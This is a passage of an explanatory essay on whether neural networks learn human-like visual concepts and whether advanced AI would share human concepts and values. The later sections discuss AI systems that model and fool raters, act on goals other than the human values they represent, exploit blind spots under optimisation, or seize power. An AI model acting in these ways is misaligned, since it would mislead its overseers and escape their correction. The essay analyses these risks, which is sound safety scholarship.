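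| Network | Hidden shapes named |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, diet tuned for accuracy | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50, diet tuned for shape | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |

Training on repainted photographs helped little here, as it did on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams. The diet tuned for shape therefore seems to have taught the network to combine distant parts of a picture, as well as making it less sensitive to texture.

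The comparison with the three large multimodal models is less reliable. Lu and colleagues say they asked these models to look for the shape, but the instructions they print are only to give the one ImageNet label that best fits the image. A model that named the scene may still have detected the cat. These models are also old, though ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) reports that newer models still have difficulty with overall shape.

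The diet also made the balanced network more resistant to noise, bad weather and image compression. Under a standard adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. But the attack could change each pixel value by only 0.001 of its range, about a thirtieth of the usual limit of 8/255, so the balanced network was still much less resistant than researchers expect of a robust network.

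### Training on the parts people use

Researchers can also leave the photographs alone and change the goal of training. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the ClickMe players' maps for this. They called their method harmonization. It penalises a network when its own map of important pixels differs from the players' map. Training minimises

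labelling error + *λ* Σᵢ ‖*z*(*P*ᵢ*g*)⁺ − *z*(*P*ᵢ*φ*)⁺‖

where *g* is the network's map, *φ* is the human map, and *P*ᵢ shrinks a map to the *i*-th of several resolutions. The function *z* puts both maps on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only the areas of above-average importance. The network therefore has to rely on roughly the same regions as people, but it doesn't have to match every pixel.

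Without harmonization, none of 84 networks scored above 38% for agreement with the players, on a scale where 100% is the agreement among people. Only half did better than a single average map, which mostly marked the centre of the picture. Harmonization raised one vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy also rose by 4%. Two convolutional networks improved similarly, and a third gained agreement but hardly any accuracy.

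A network might learn to imitate the maps without using the features as people do. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs with 1% to 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although its training had not required this. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks also predict IT neurons better.

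With harmonization, a network can rely more on human cues without becoming less accurate. Fine-tuning on brain recordings brought very small gains and reduced accuracy somewhat. But harmonization used people's maps of nearly 200,000 photographs.

### Naming pictures and modelling them

Classifiers are trained to label pictures, which is called discriminative training, while image generators learn what pictures are like through generative training. The mistakes of Imagen, a generator, matched people's more closely than those of any other model Jaini and colleagues tested, which seemed to favour generative training.

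Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, traced Imagen's advantage to a simpler cause, the shrinking of its input pictures, which removes fine detail. When the team blurred the pictures given to ordinary classifiers, without retraining them, most made mistakes more like people's, and some matched people more closely than Imagen did. A program that searched for the best filter also arrived at a blur.

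They suggest that the blur imitates how little fine detail the visual cortex receives when people see a picture only briefly, as they do in these experiments. If so, some of the apparent difference between networks and people comes from the input rather than from what each has learned. That can't explain the effect of Lu and colleagues' diet, since they tested all their networks on clear pictures.

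To isolate the goal of training, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* used a network that can do both jobs. The network gives every combination of picture *x* and label *y* a probability, which splits into two parts:

log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*)

The term *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the label given the picture, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of the picture itself. The researchers trained 11 versions that differed only in the relative weight of these two terms, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative. They compared the versions with people on six tests, and an intermediate weight came closest to people on all six.

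The best weight was between about 0.5 and 0.6 for most tests, but it was 0.3 for relying on the same parts of the picture as the ClickMe players and 0.8 for being unsure about the same pictures as people. An earlier study had found that a generative network's judgments of how glossy a surface looks were closer to people's than a classifier's were. But when the networks had the same design, purely discriminative training beat purely generative training, and a half-and-half mixture beat both.

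Purely generative training failed partly because that version never learned to categorise, which several of the tests require. Shape bias by itself kept rising with the generative weight, and reached about 0.7 in the best mixtures. Intermediate weights scored best on the shape-bias test because the researchers also counted accuracy. Adding some generative training to a classifier brought it closer to people on all six tests, which is a more informative result. One plausible reason is that a classifier can succeed by recognising a patch of fur, whereas a model of whole pictures also has to learn which arrangements of parts are likely.

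### Guidance from language

An ordinary label identifies a picture as a cat but doesn't indicate that cats are more like dogs than like lorries. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) added this information in two ways. In the explicit version, they used a language model to turn a description of each category into a list of numbers, then trained the vision network to make its representations of pictures as similar to one another as the category descriptions were. In the implicit version, they inserted part of a language model between the vision network and its final classifier. The language model stayed fixed in both versions.

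Both kinds of guidance shifted networks from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images and made them rely less on misleading cues. In one test, networks learned to tell women from men using photographs in which most of the women were blonde and most of the men were not. For women who were not blonde, accuracy was 28% with ordinary training, 48% with explicit guidance and 54% with implicit guidance. In another test, networks learned to recognise waterbirds from pictures that mostly showed them against water. When the background was land, accuracy was 13%, 18% and 20%, in the same order.

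Guessing between two answers would give 50% in both tests. Language therefore weakened these shortcuts but didn't remove them, and the background still usually determined the answer for waterbirds. The gains in ordinary accuracy also varied with the network's design. On 100 ImageNet categories, explicit guidance raised a ResNet-50 from 71.5% to 80.6%, but raised a vision transformer only from 54.8% to 56.2%. The implicit version added new layers and used a different training algorithm, so the explicit version better isolates what language contributes.

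### A common outcome or a designed one?

These methods differ in how much information about people they give a network. Harmonization, AligNet and language guidance all supply human judgments or groupings, so their success is weak evidence that a network would learn to see as we do without them. Linsley and colleagues conclude that more internet data alone won't produce human-like vision, and that researchers should model their training data and learning principles on biology.

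The developmental diet and the generative mixtures are better evidence that different learners come to use the same cues, because neither gives a network information about which parts of a picture matter or which objects belong together. The same is true of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier, for which adversarial changes to images often made sense to people. If quite different changes to training all lead networks towards the cues people use, those cues are probably useful to many kinds of learner.

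But researchers chose these conditions because they hoped to make networks more human-like. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings before selecting three. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published, which makes success look easier than it is. The mixture that best matched the ClickMe maps differed from the one that best matched people's uncertainty, so a designer could make a network more human-like in one respect but not in another.

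The diet tuned for accuracy is the most encouraging case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It doubled the network's shape bias and slightly improved its accuracy, so an engineer with no interest in human vision might have chosen it. But that engineer would have had little reason to try blurred, low-contrast photographs, and the accuracy score depended on categories that people had defined.

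Overall, the experiments fit convergent abstraction best, since networks use more human-like cues when their data and training resemble ours. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that these conditions are not unique to people. Any learner that moves through the world will see objects look blurred at a distance and faint in fog, so it might learn to use the same cues without specially designed training data.

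In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels on videos, including some from cameras worn by infants. They imitated the development of colour vision and sharpness, and kept the frames in their natural order. Networks that began with this training and then had standard training recognised objects and judged depth better than networks that had only the standard training. Poor early eyesight therefore provided something that natural video alone did not. But the tests measured performance, and a network can improve at both tasks without becoming more like a person.

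## Will advanced AI share human concepts?

Nobody has run these experiments on a system far more capable than people, so predictions about such a system's concepts have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Some researchers expect machines to find the concepts people use, because the world makes those concepts useful. Others expect agreement only while machines and people learn under similar conditions, and still others expect machines to use concepts that would make little sense to us. Much of the debate has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, and it relies more on argument than on experiments.

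### Natural concepts

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether AI might come to pursue human values without any special effort by its designers. The argument begins with a perfect physical simulation of a forest, which contains everything there is to know about trees but doesn't mark which atoms belong to a tree. To give a machine a goal about trees, someone would still have to specify how to find them among the atoms. Similarly, a perfect simulation of people would contain human values but wouldn't identify them.

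Many trained networks have a single unit, or a simple direction in their activity, that responds to trees. This happens in networks with various designs and training data, so Wentworth infers that the explanation lies mostly in trees themselves. Noise soon wipes out most facts about a tree, such as the exact position of each molecule, so they make no predictable difference to anything far away. The concept "tree" keeps the facts that do make a predictable difference, and using it saves a great deal of a network's limited capacity.

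Wentworth argues that human values can be part of a natural concept even if they are an arbitrary product of evolution, since trees are one too. In this view, values are part of the natural concept "human", much as a branching pattern is part of the concept "tree". Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world would represent human values in some simple way.

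Developers would then have to get the system to act on that representation. They might train it on people's ratings of its behaviour, but ratings are only a proxy for what people value, because raters make mistakes and can be fooled. The system could score well by using its existing model of human values, but it could score even better by modelling the raters, mistakes included. Wentworth hoped the ratings would be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' quirks, though there may be no such middle ground. Even if the system had a simple representation of human values, Wentworth put the chance of success at this stage at only 10–20%.

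Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, which fits Wentworth's overall short-term figure of about 10%. His long-term figure was perhaps half that. So Wentworth, the leading proponent of natural abstractions, thought machines would probably represent what we value, but that this would probably not be enough to make them safe.

Wentworth's clearest example of a natural abstraction is still the box of gas. *The Plan* (2025) explains why the observer hardly matters. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so even a superintelligence with a tiny measurement error would soon know only the few quantities that stay fixed. But a gas is an unusually favourable case, because chaos leaves little else to know. Far more information about a dog persists, and for far longer, and different observers could find different parts of it useful. Wentworth also lists large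 gaps in the theory. It covers what information a good summary must carry, but much less of how a mind would represent it. It is even less clear how a trained network comes to represent patterns in the world.

### Olah's curve

The natural abstraction hypothesis has to explain why so many networks have used texture where people use shape, and why tiny changes fool them. One explanation comes from Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, described it after long discussions with Olah, while warning that the account was an interpretation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's.)

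Olah imagines a graph of how easily people can understand a model's concepts as the model becomes more powerful. Very simple models are easy to understand. The curve falls for somewhat stronger models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. It rises as better models form clearer concepts, then falls again around human level, where the concepts are still crisp but become alien to us.

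On this account, texture bias and adversarial examples belong to the trough of confused concepts and should disappear in stronger models. Some of the evidence fits. Networks trained on images and text did far better than ResNet-50 on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams. The large gains in shape bias since 2018 also fit, but they are weaker evidence because the shape-bias score has so many faults.

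Other evidence fits less well. Olah's example of rising clarity was that InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) has more understandable concepts than the older AlexNet, but it had a lower shape bias than AlexNet in the first cue-conflict experiment. A network's concepts can apparently become easier to understand while its choices become less like ours. Adversarial examples also still affect later networks. People can produce static that CLIP scores as a better match for "cat" than any real photograph of a cat.

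The curve is also hard to refute, because stronger networks that become more like people may be climbing out of the trough, while those that become less like people may have passed the peak. Linsley and colleagues found that similarity to IT cortex started to fall at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, well before networks matched people on that test. To reconcile this with the curve, a defender must assume that the fall is a quirk of ImageNet or of the few brain recordings used to measure it.

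### Convergent concepts

Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast through water, although their ancestors were very different. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares shared concepts to these shared shapes. The shape also requires a spine. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same seas with quite different bodies. Whether two learners agree on a concept may likewise depend on the data and pressures they share.

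Some pressures affect every learner. For example, computation always uses resources, so all learners gain from compressing what they know. By the post's reasoning, we should therefore expect visiting aliens to know arithmetic, geometry and the idea of a solid object. If they lived at roughly our scale, they would probably also have concepts like containers, paths and tools. But they would need to study human life before they shared our concepts of chairs, money or promises.

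The post's main example from vision is the multi-resolution classifier. Changes to a picture that fool it often make sense to people, so the human-like concept seems to depend on a design that compares the picture at several scales. The example is weaker than the post suggests, because stronger attacks later fooled the classifier on most pictures, and the method used to find the changes affects how meaningful they look.

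A reader commenting on the post questions whether the convergent and natural hypotheses differ. If the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to use few resources, every capable learner faces them, and a convergent concept is effectively a natural one. The hypotheses differ only if learners must also share something more specific, such as a body, a kind of training or a source of data.

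### Alien concepts

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) quotes him as writing that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and offering GPT-3, an early language model, as an example. Wentworth thought this was their main disagreement and gave Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right.

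Yudkowsky's own comment under the post is more moderate. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects concepts about what one can do with things to match ours less well, and reflective concepts to differ most, because their boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. For example, a machine with nothing like human effort may have no general notion of "easy to understand".

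Experiments on vision seem to support the view that an AI's concepts could be somewhat alien even for ordinary objects. Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned to recognise frogs from patterns that people cannot see. If people rely on a frog's legs rather than such patterns only because of how human eyes work, there is no reason to expect a machine with different senses to do the same.

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) generalises this doubt with a simple game. Two programs each control a 6 by 6 grid of pixels and can turn any pixel black or white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for black pixels in the central 4 by 4 square and white pixels around the rim. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably form a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "middle square". Both have the same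 environment, inputs and memory limits, but their different goals lead them to divide the grid differently.

The post argues that learners will share concepts only if their senses, surroundings, constraints and goals are all similar. With so many conditions, the natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike. A reply in the comments rejects most of these conditions, arguing that a narrow agent may need only a few natural concepts but a general one will eventually need nearly all of them, whatever its goal. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. An agent could manage without such concepts only by using enormous amounts of computation or data. On this account, the lack of convergence in the pixel game does not refute the hypothesis, though a lack of convergence among capable,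 general agents with different goals would.

That is a good answer to the game, but it leaves open how general an agent must be. More varied training data might not settle the question either. Photographs, satellite images and medical scans all come from instruments that people designed and pointed at things they found interesting. Systems trained on all of them could agree because the data reflect a human view of the world. Physics gives another reason for doubt. Scientists use different theories at different scales, and these are not always easy to reconcile. A mind that worked mainly at some other scale might have little use for our concepts.

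### How the positions account for the evidence

| Finding | Natural concepts | Convergent concepts | Alien concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained only to name objects predict IT neurons | Expected | Expected, because both systems learned from everyday scenes | Assumes that the agreement does not extend far beyond simple predictive concepts |
| Different networks learn the same faint patterns | Assumes that richer training would remove them | Expected, because the networks share data and training methods | Expected |
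| Networks with richer training recognise how parts are arranged | Expected | Expected if the new training is closer to human experience | Assumes that the important differences lie elsewhere |
| Similarity to visual cortex levels off | Assumes that the tests or the training are too narrow | Compatible, like most other trends | Expected |

The convergent position needs the fewest extra assumptions, but this is partly because it predicts so little. Its supporters can explain almost any result afterwards by citing a difference in data, design or training. To make a prediction, they have to say before the experiment which condition matters. Raugel and colleagues' comparison of photographs, satellite images and pictures of cells comes close to such a test, but the results gave some support to both the convergent and the natural positions.

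The four findings don't refute Yudkowsky's moderate version of the alien position, but they give it little support, because it concerns reflective concepts and the experiments tested concepts such as dogs and chairs. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the claim of alien minds in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is untestable and not based on evidence. This criticism is too strong for the claim about concepts in general, since researchers can compare how people and machines group things. It applies better to predictions about superhuman machines that no result from a weaker machine could count against.

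### From present models to superhuman ones

Even if present models shared all our concepts of objects, stronger models might replace those concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) compares the problem to that of a modern physicist who travels back to the year 500 with a box of electronics. Nobody there can follow the physicist's explanation, because it relies on better concepts than theirs. A machine that reasoned in terms of more advanced physics could leave us in the same position. If it offered to explain itself, we would have to trust a translation we could not check.

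A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that advanced AI will probably not share human concepts. Our picture of the world leads us to make errors, and a mind may need a different picture to make far fewer. Very capable machines might therefore converge on the same concepts, which would fit the idea behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, without sharing ours.

Older concepts can remain useful after better ones are learned, though. Physicists who know that a chair is mostly empty space still use the word "chair", because calculating with atoms would waste effort. Another commenter recalls Yudkowsky giving a similar example, that the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond stays stable as a mind learns more. A machine with limited computing power would also have reason to keep some everyday human concepts alongside its more advanced ones, to save computation.

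It also matters how much more intelligent than people a machine has to be before its concepts change. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an interview summary, includes a guess that systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts we can understand. People could then oversee those systems and ask them to help with the next ones. No existing measure gives "ten times as intelligent" a clear meaning, so this is a hope about the shape of Olah's curve, not a forecast. The vision experiments can't locate the turning point, because very few of the networks were more accurate than people, and those only at one narrow task.

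### From objects to values

Dogs exist whether or not anyone has a concept of them, so two very different learners can both correct their concepts by observing dogs. It is less clear what could correct their concepts of kindness if they disagreed. Commenters discussing Yudkowsky's remarks point out that many human values concern feelings, such as pain and delight, or people's wish to control their own futures, all of which depend on what people are like inside. Yudkowsky accordingly regards human values as heavily reflective, and expects them to be much less natural concepts for machines than electrons are. A comment under *The Plan* makes the same point about love and humour.

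Advanced AI may learn concepts of human feelings because those feelings are facts about the world that help predict what people do. A machine predicting whether customers will return a product, or whether voters will support a law, does better if it represents what they care about. It doesn't need to feel disappointment to have an accurate concept of it. This reasoning supports Wentworth's claim that systems will represent human values somehow, but a machine could represent those values without sharing them.

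People's concept of goodness may also be unfinished. *Dialogue*, an exchange between Gabriel Alfour and an AI safety researcher known as davidad, discusses the thesis that neither people nor language models have yet discovered a natural abstraction of good. Our moral judgments work fairly well close to ordinary experience and fail badly outside it. On this thesis, discovering the abstraction would help us decide which of two constitutions is better, or what someone with power over everyone else ought to do. If people can't answer such questions, a machine could learn our moral concept perfectly and still be unable to answer them.

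davidad is more hopeful about present systems. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports davidad's view that some language models are already good enough for their further reflection and improvement to benefit humanity more likely than not. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats this kind of hope as the place where its distinction matters most. If models such as Claude Opus 3 have found a natural concept of goodness, handing more decisions to them could go well. If they have one that merely matches ours under present conditions, they could behave admirably for years and then fail when more depends on them. A comment under the post favours the second possibility, because human moral instincts evolved in social primates that cooperate with many non-relatives. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies might have evolved very different ones.

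Comparisons with visual cortex don't show which of these views is correct. None of the experiments tested networks or monkeys for a concept of good, so the finding that networks group lizards with other animals is only weak evidence that they will learn the concept of fairness. Language models give more direct evidence because people often write about fairness, but the models' agreement with us could come from training on what we wrote.

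### From having a concept to being guided by it

A system can represent a concept accurately but hardly use it. Hermann and colleagues recovered more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected. Wentworth's 10–20% estimate concerns a more dangerous version of this gap, in which a machine accurately represents what people value but acts on something else.

Replying to Yudkowsky's comment a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI would not use a concept like "easy to understand" as a person does. It might still have the human version as part of its model of people. A capable system could therefore have a good model of human concepts alongside its own concepts, and use that model to talk to us. We could then infer from a fluent conversation about justice that the system had a good model of people, but not which concepts guided its plans.

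Wentworth's extreme case is an AI that predicts everything from quantum fields. It could pass a written exam by simulating how the examiner would react to each possible answer, without ever thinking about the subject as a student would. A reader objects that the AI could also predict what people would call "the company" or "an acceptable result". If it can always do that, its private concepts seem to make little practical difference. The objection succeeds if the AI has a reason to consult its model of us every time, and if that model stays accurate in situations no person has ever faced. Whether it has such a reason depends on its goals, so the problem becomes one about its goals rather than its concepts.

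Because an AI could have two sets of concepts, the most extreme form of the alien position is also hard to defend. Another comment points out that a machine without access to human concepts could not read our science and would have to rediscover it through slow experiments. It would also be bad at manipulating us, so a dangerous machine would more plausibly understand us very well.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think human concepts might guide AI. Evolution could not have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing before developers start shaping their behaviour, so these concepts are available when training starts to form their motives. Carlsmith also notes that fairly simple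 training has produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to new situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this argument. On their book's website, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, they consider whether learning from people would lead machines to value our ideas, and answer "Yes, but this doesn’t help much." They compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is astronomically easier but still hopeless. The comparison assumes that training hits its target about as blindly as a monkey types, which Carlsmith disputes. On another page, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that a few human-like drives would not be enough. A machine with a strange version of curiosity, for example, might preserve people, but only after altering them to suit its taste.

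In the comment about electrons, Yudkowsky also doubted that, even if a machine had a good equivalent of a human concept, current training methods could reliably make it the machine's goal. Yudkowsky suspected that this doubt explained more of the disagreement with Wentworth than the question of alien concepts did. Wentworth replied that they probably didn't disagree about training, because most of Wentworth's hopes did not depend on it. One alternative is to find the concept inside the network and direct the machine's planning at it, though Wentworth admits that researchers might not recognise the concept when they saw it.

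### From ordinary cases to optimised ones

Close agreement on ordinary examples can hide a disagreement that matters a great deal once something searches for extreme ones. Suppose people would give each item in a large collection a score *H*, and a machine gives it the score

*M* = *H* + *E*

where *E* is the machine's error. The items could be pictures scored for how much they look like a dog, or plans scored for how good they are. Suppose *H* and *E* are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two scores is then

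1/√(1 + 1) ≈ 0.71

which would be a respectable result in most of the experiments on networks and brains.

Now the machine searches for an item that it scores at 6. Only about one item in 90,000 scores that high. Because *H* and *E* vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average, so the expected human score is

6 × 1/(1 + 1) = 3

The machine doesn't overrate typical items, but it overrates this one by 3 points because searching for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it.

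In this example, the search still helps people, since an item with a human score of 3 is better than all but about one in 740. If people could pick the best of 90,000 items themselves, they would get one scoring about 4.3, so relying on the machine gets them a worse item, but still a good one.

Suppose the machine has a rare blind spot: one item in 10,000 contains a pattern that adds 10 to its score and nothing to the human one. The correlation falls only from 0.707 to 0.705, and a test on a few hundred ordinary items would probably miss the pattern. But a collection of 90,000 would contain about nine such items, and one of them would almost certainly get the highest machine score. Its expected human score is only about 1. An adversarial image is a blind spot of this kind that an attacker builds deliberately.

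*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the same lesson to goodness. Even if a machine's concept of goodness agreed with ours in a very large number of respects, strong optimisation could still find the differences. The post therefore describes further reinforcement learning, in which a system is repeatedly adjusted to earn higher scores, as a worrying source of pressure.

But a machine can choose at random from the top tenth of its scores instead of taking the highest-scoring item. In the example with the blind spot, this gives an expected human score of about 1.2, slightly better than the highest-scoring item's, with only about a one in 1,000 chance of picking an item with the misleading pattern. Selecting less strictly loses some of the benefit of a high score, but it avoids most of the risk from rare errors.

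Carlsmith similarly argues that real image classifiers can be reliable enough for everyday use, even on somewhat unfamiliar pictures, despite adversarial flaws that people lack. Carlsmith accepts that a machine pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would probably create a world with almost nothing that people value. Developers should therefore avoid building such a machine and aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such an instruction-following machine could classify many strange cases differently from us and still be safe, as long as it refused in every dangerous situation it actually encountered.

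Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction would be a better near-term aim than one trusted to run the world, but they expect attempts to build one to fail. An AI with a strong goal may search for a harmful route that its refusals don't cover, and that search is a form of optimisation against its concept of harm. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger and adds that alien motives would make it harder to predict which cases the AI would treat as harmful. He is more optimistic than they are that the approach could work, but would still consider it extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI to turn down power if its motives were strange.
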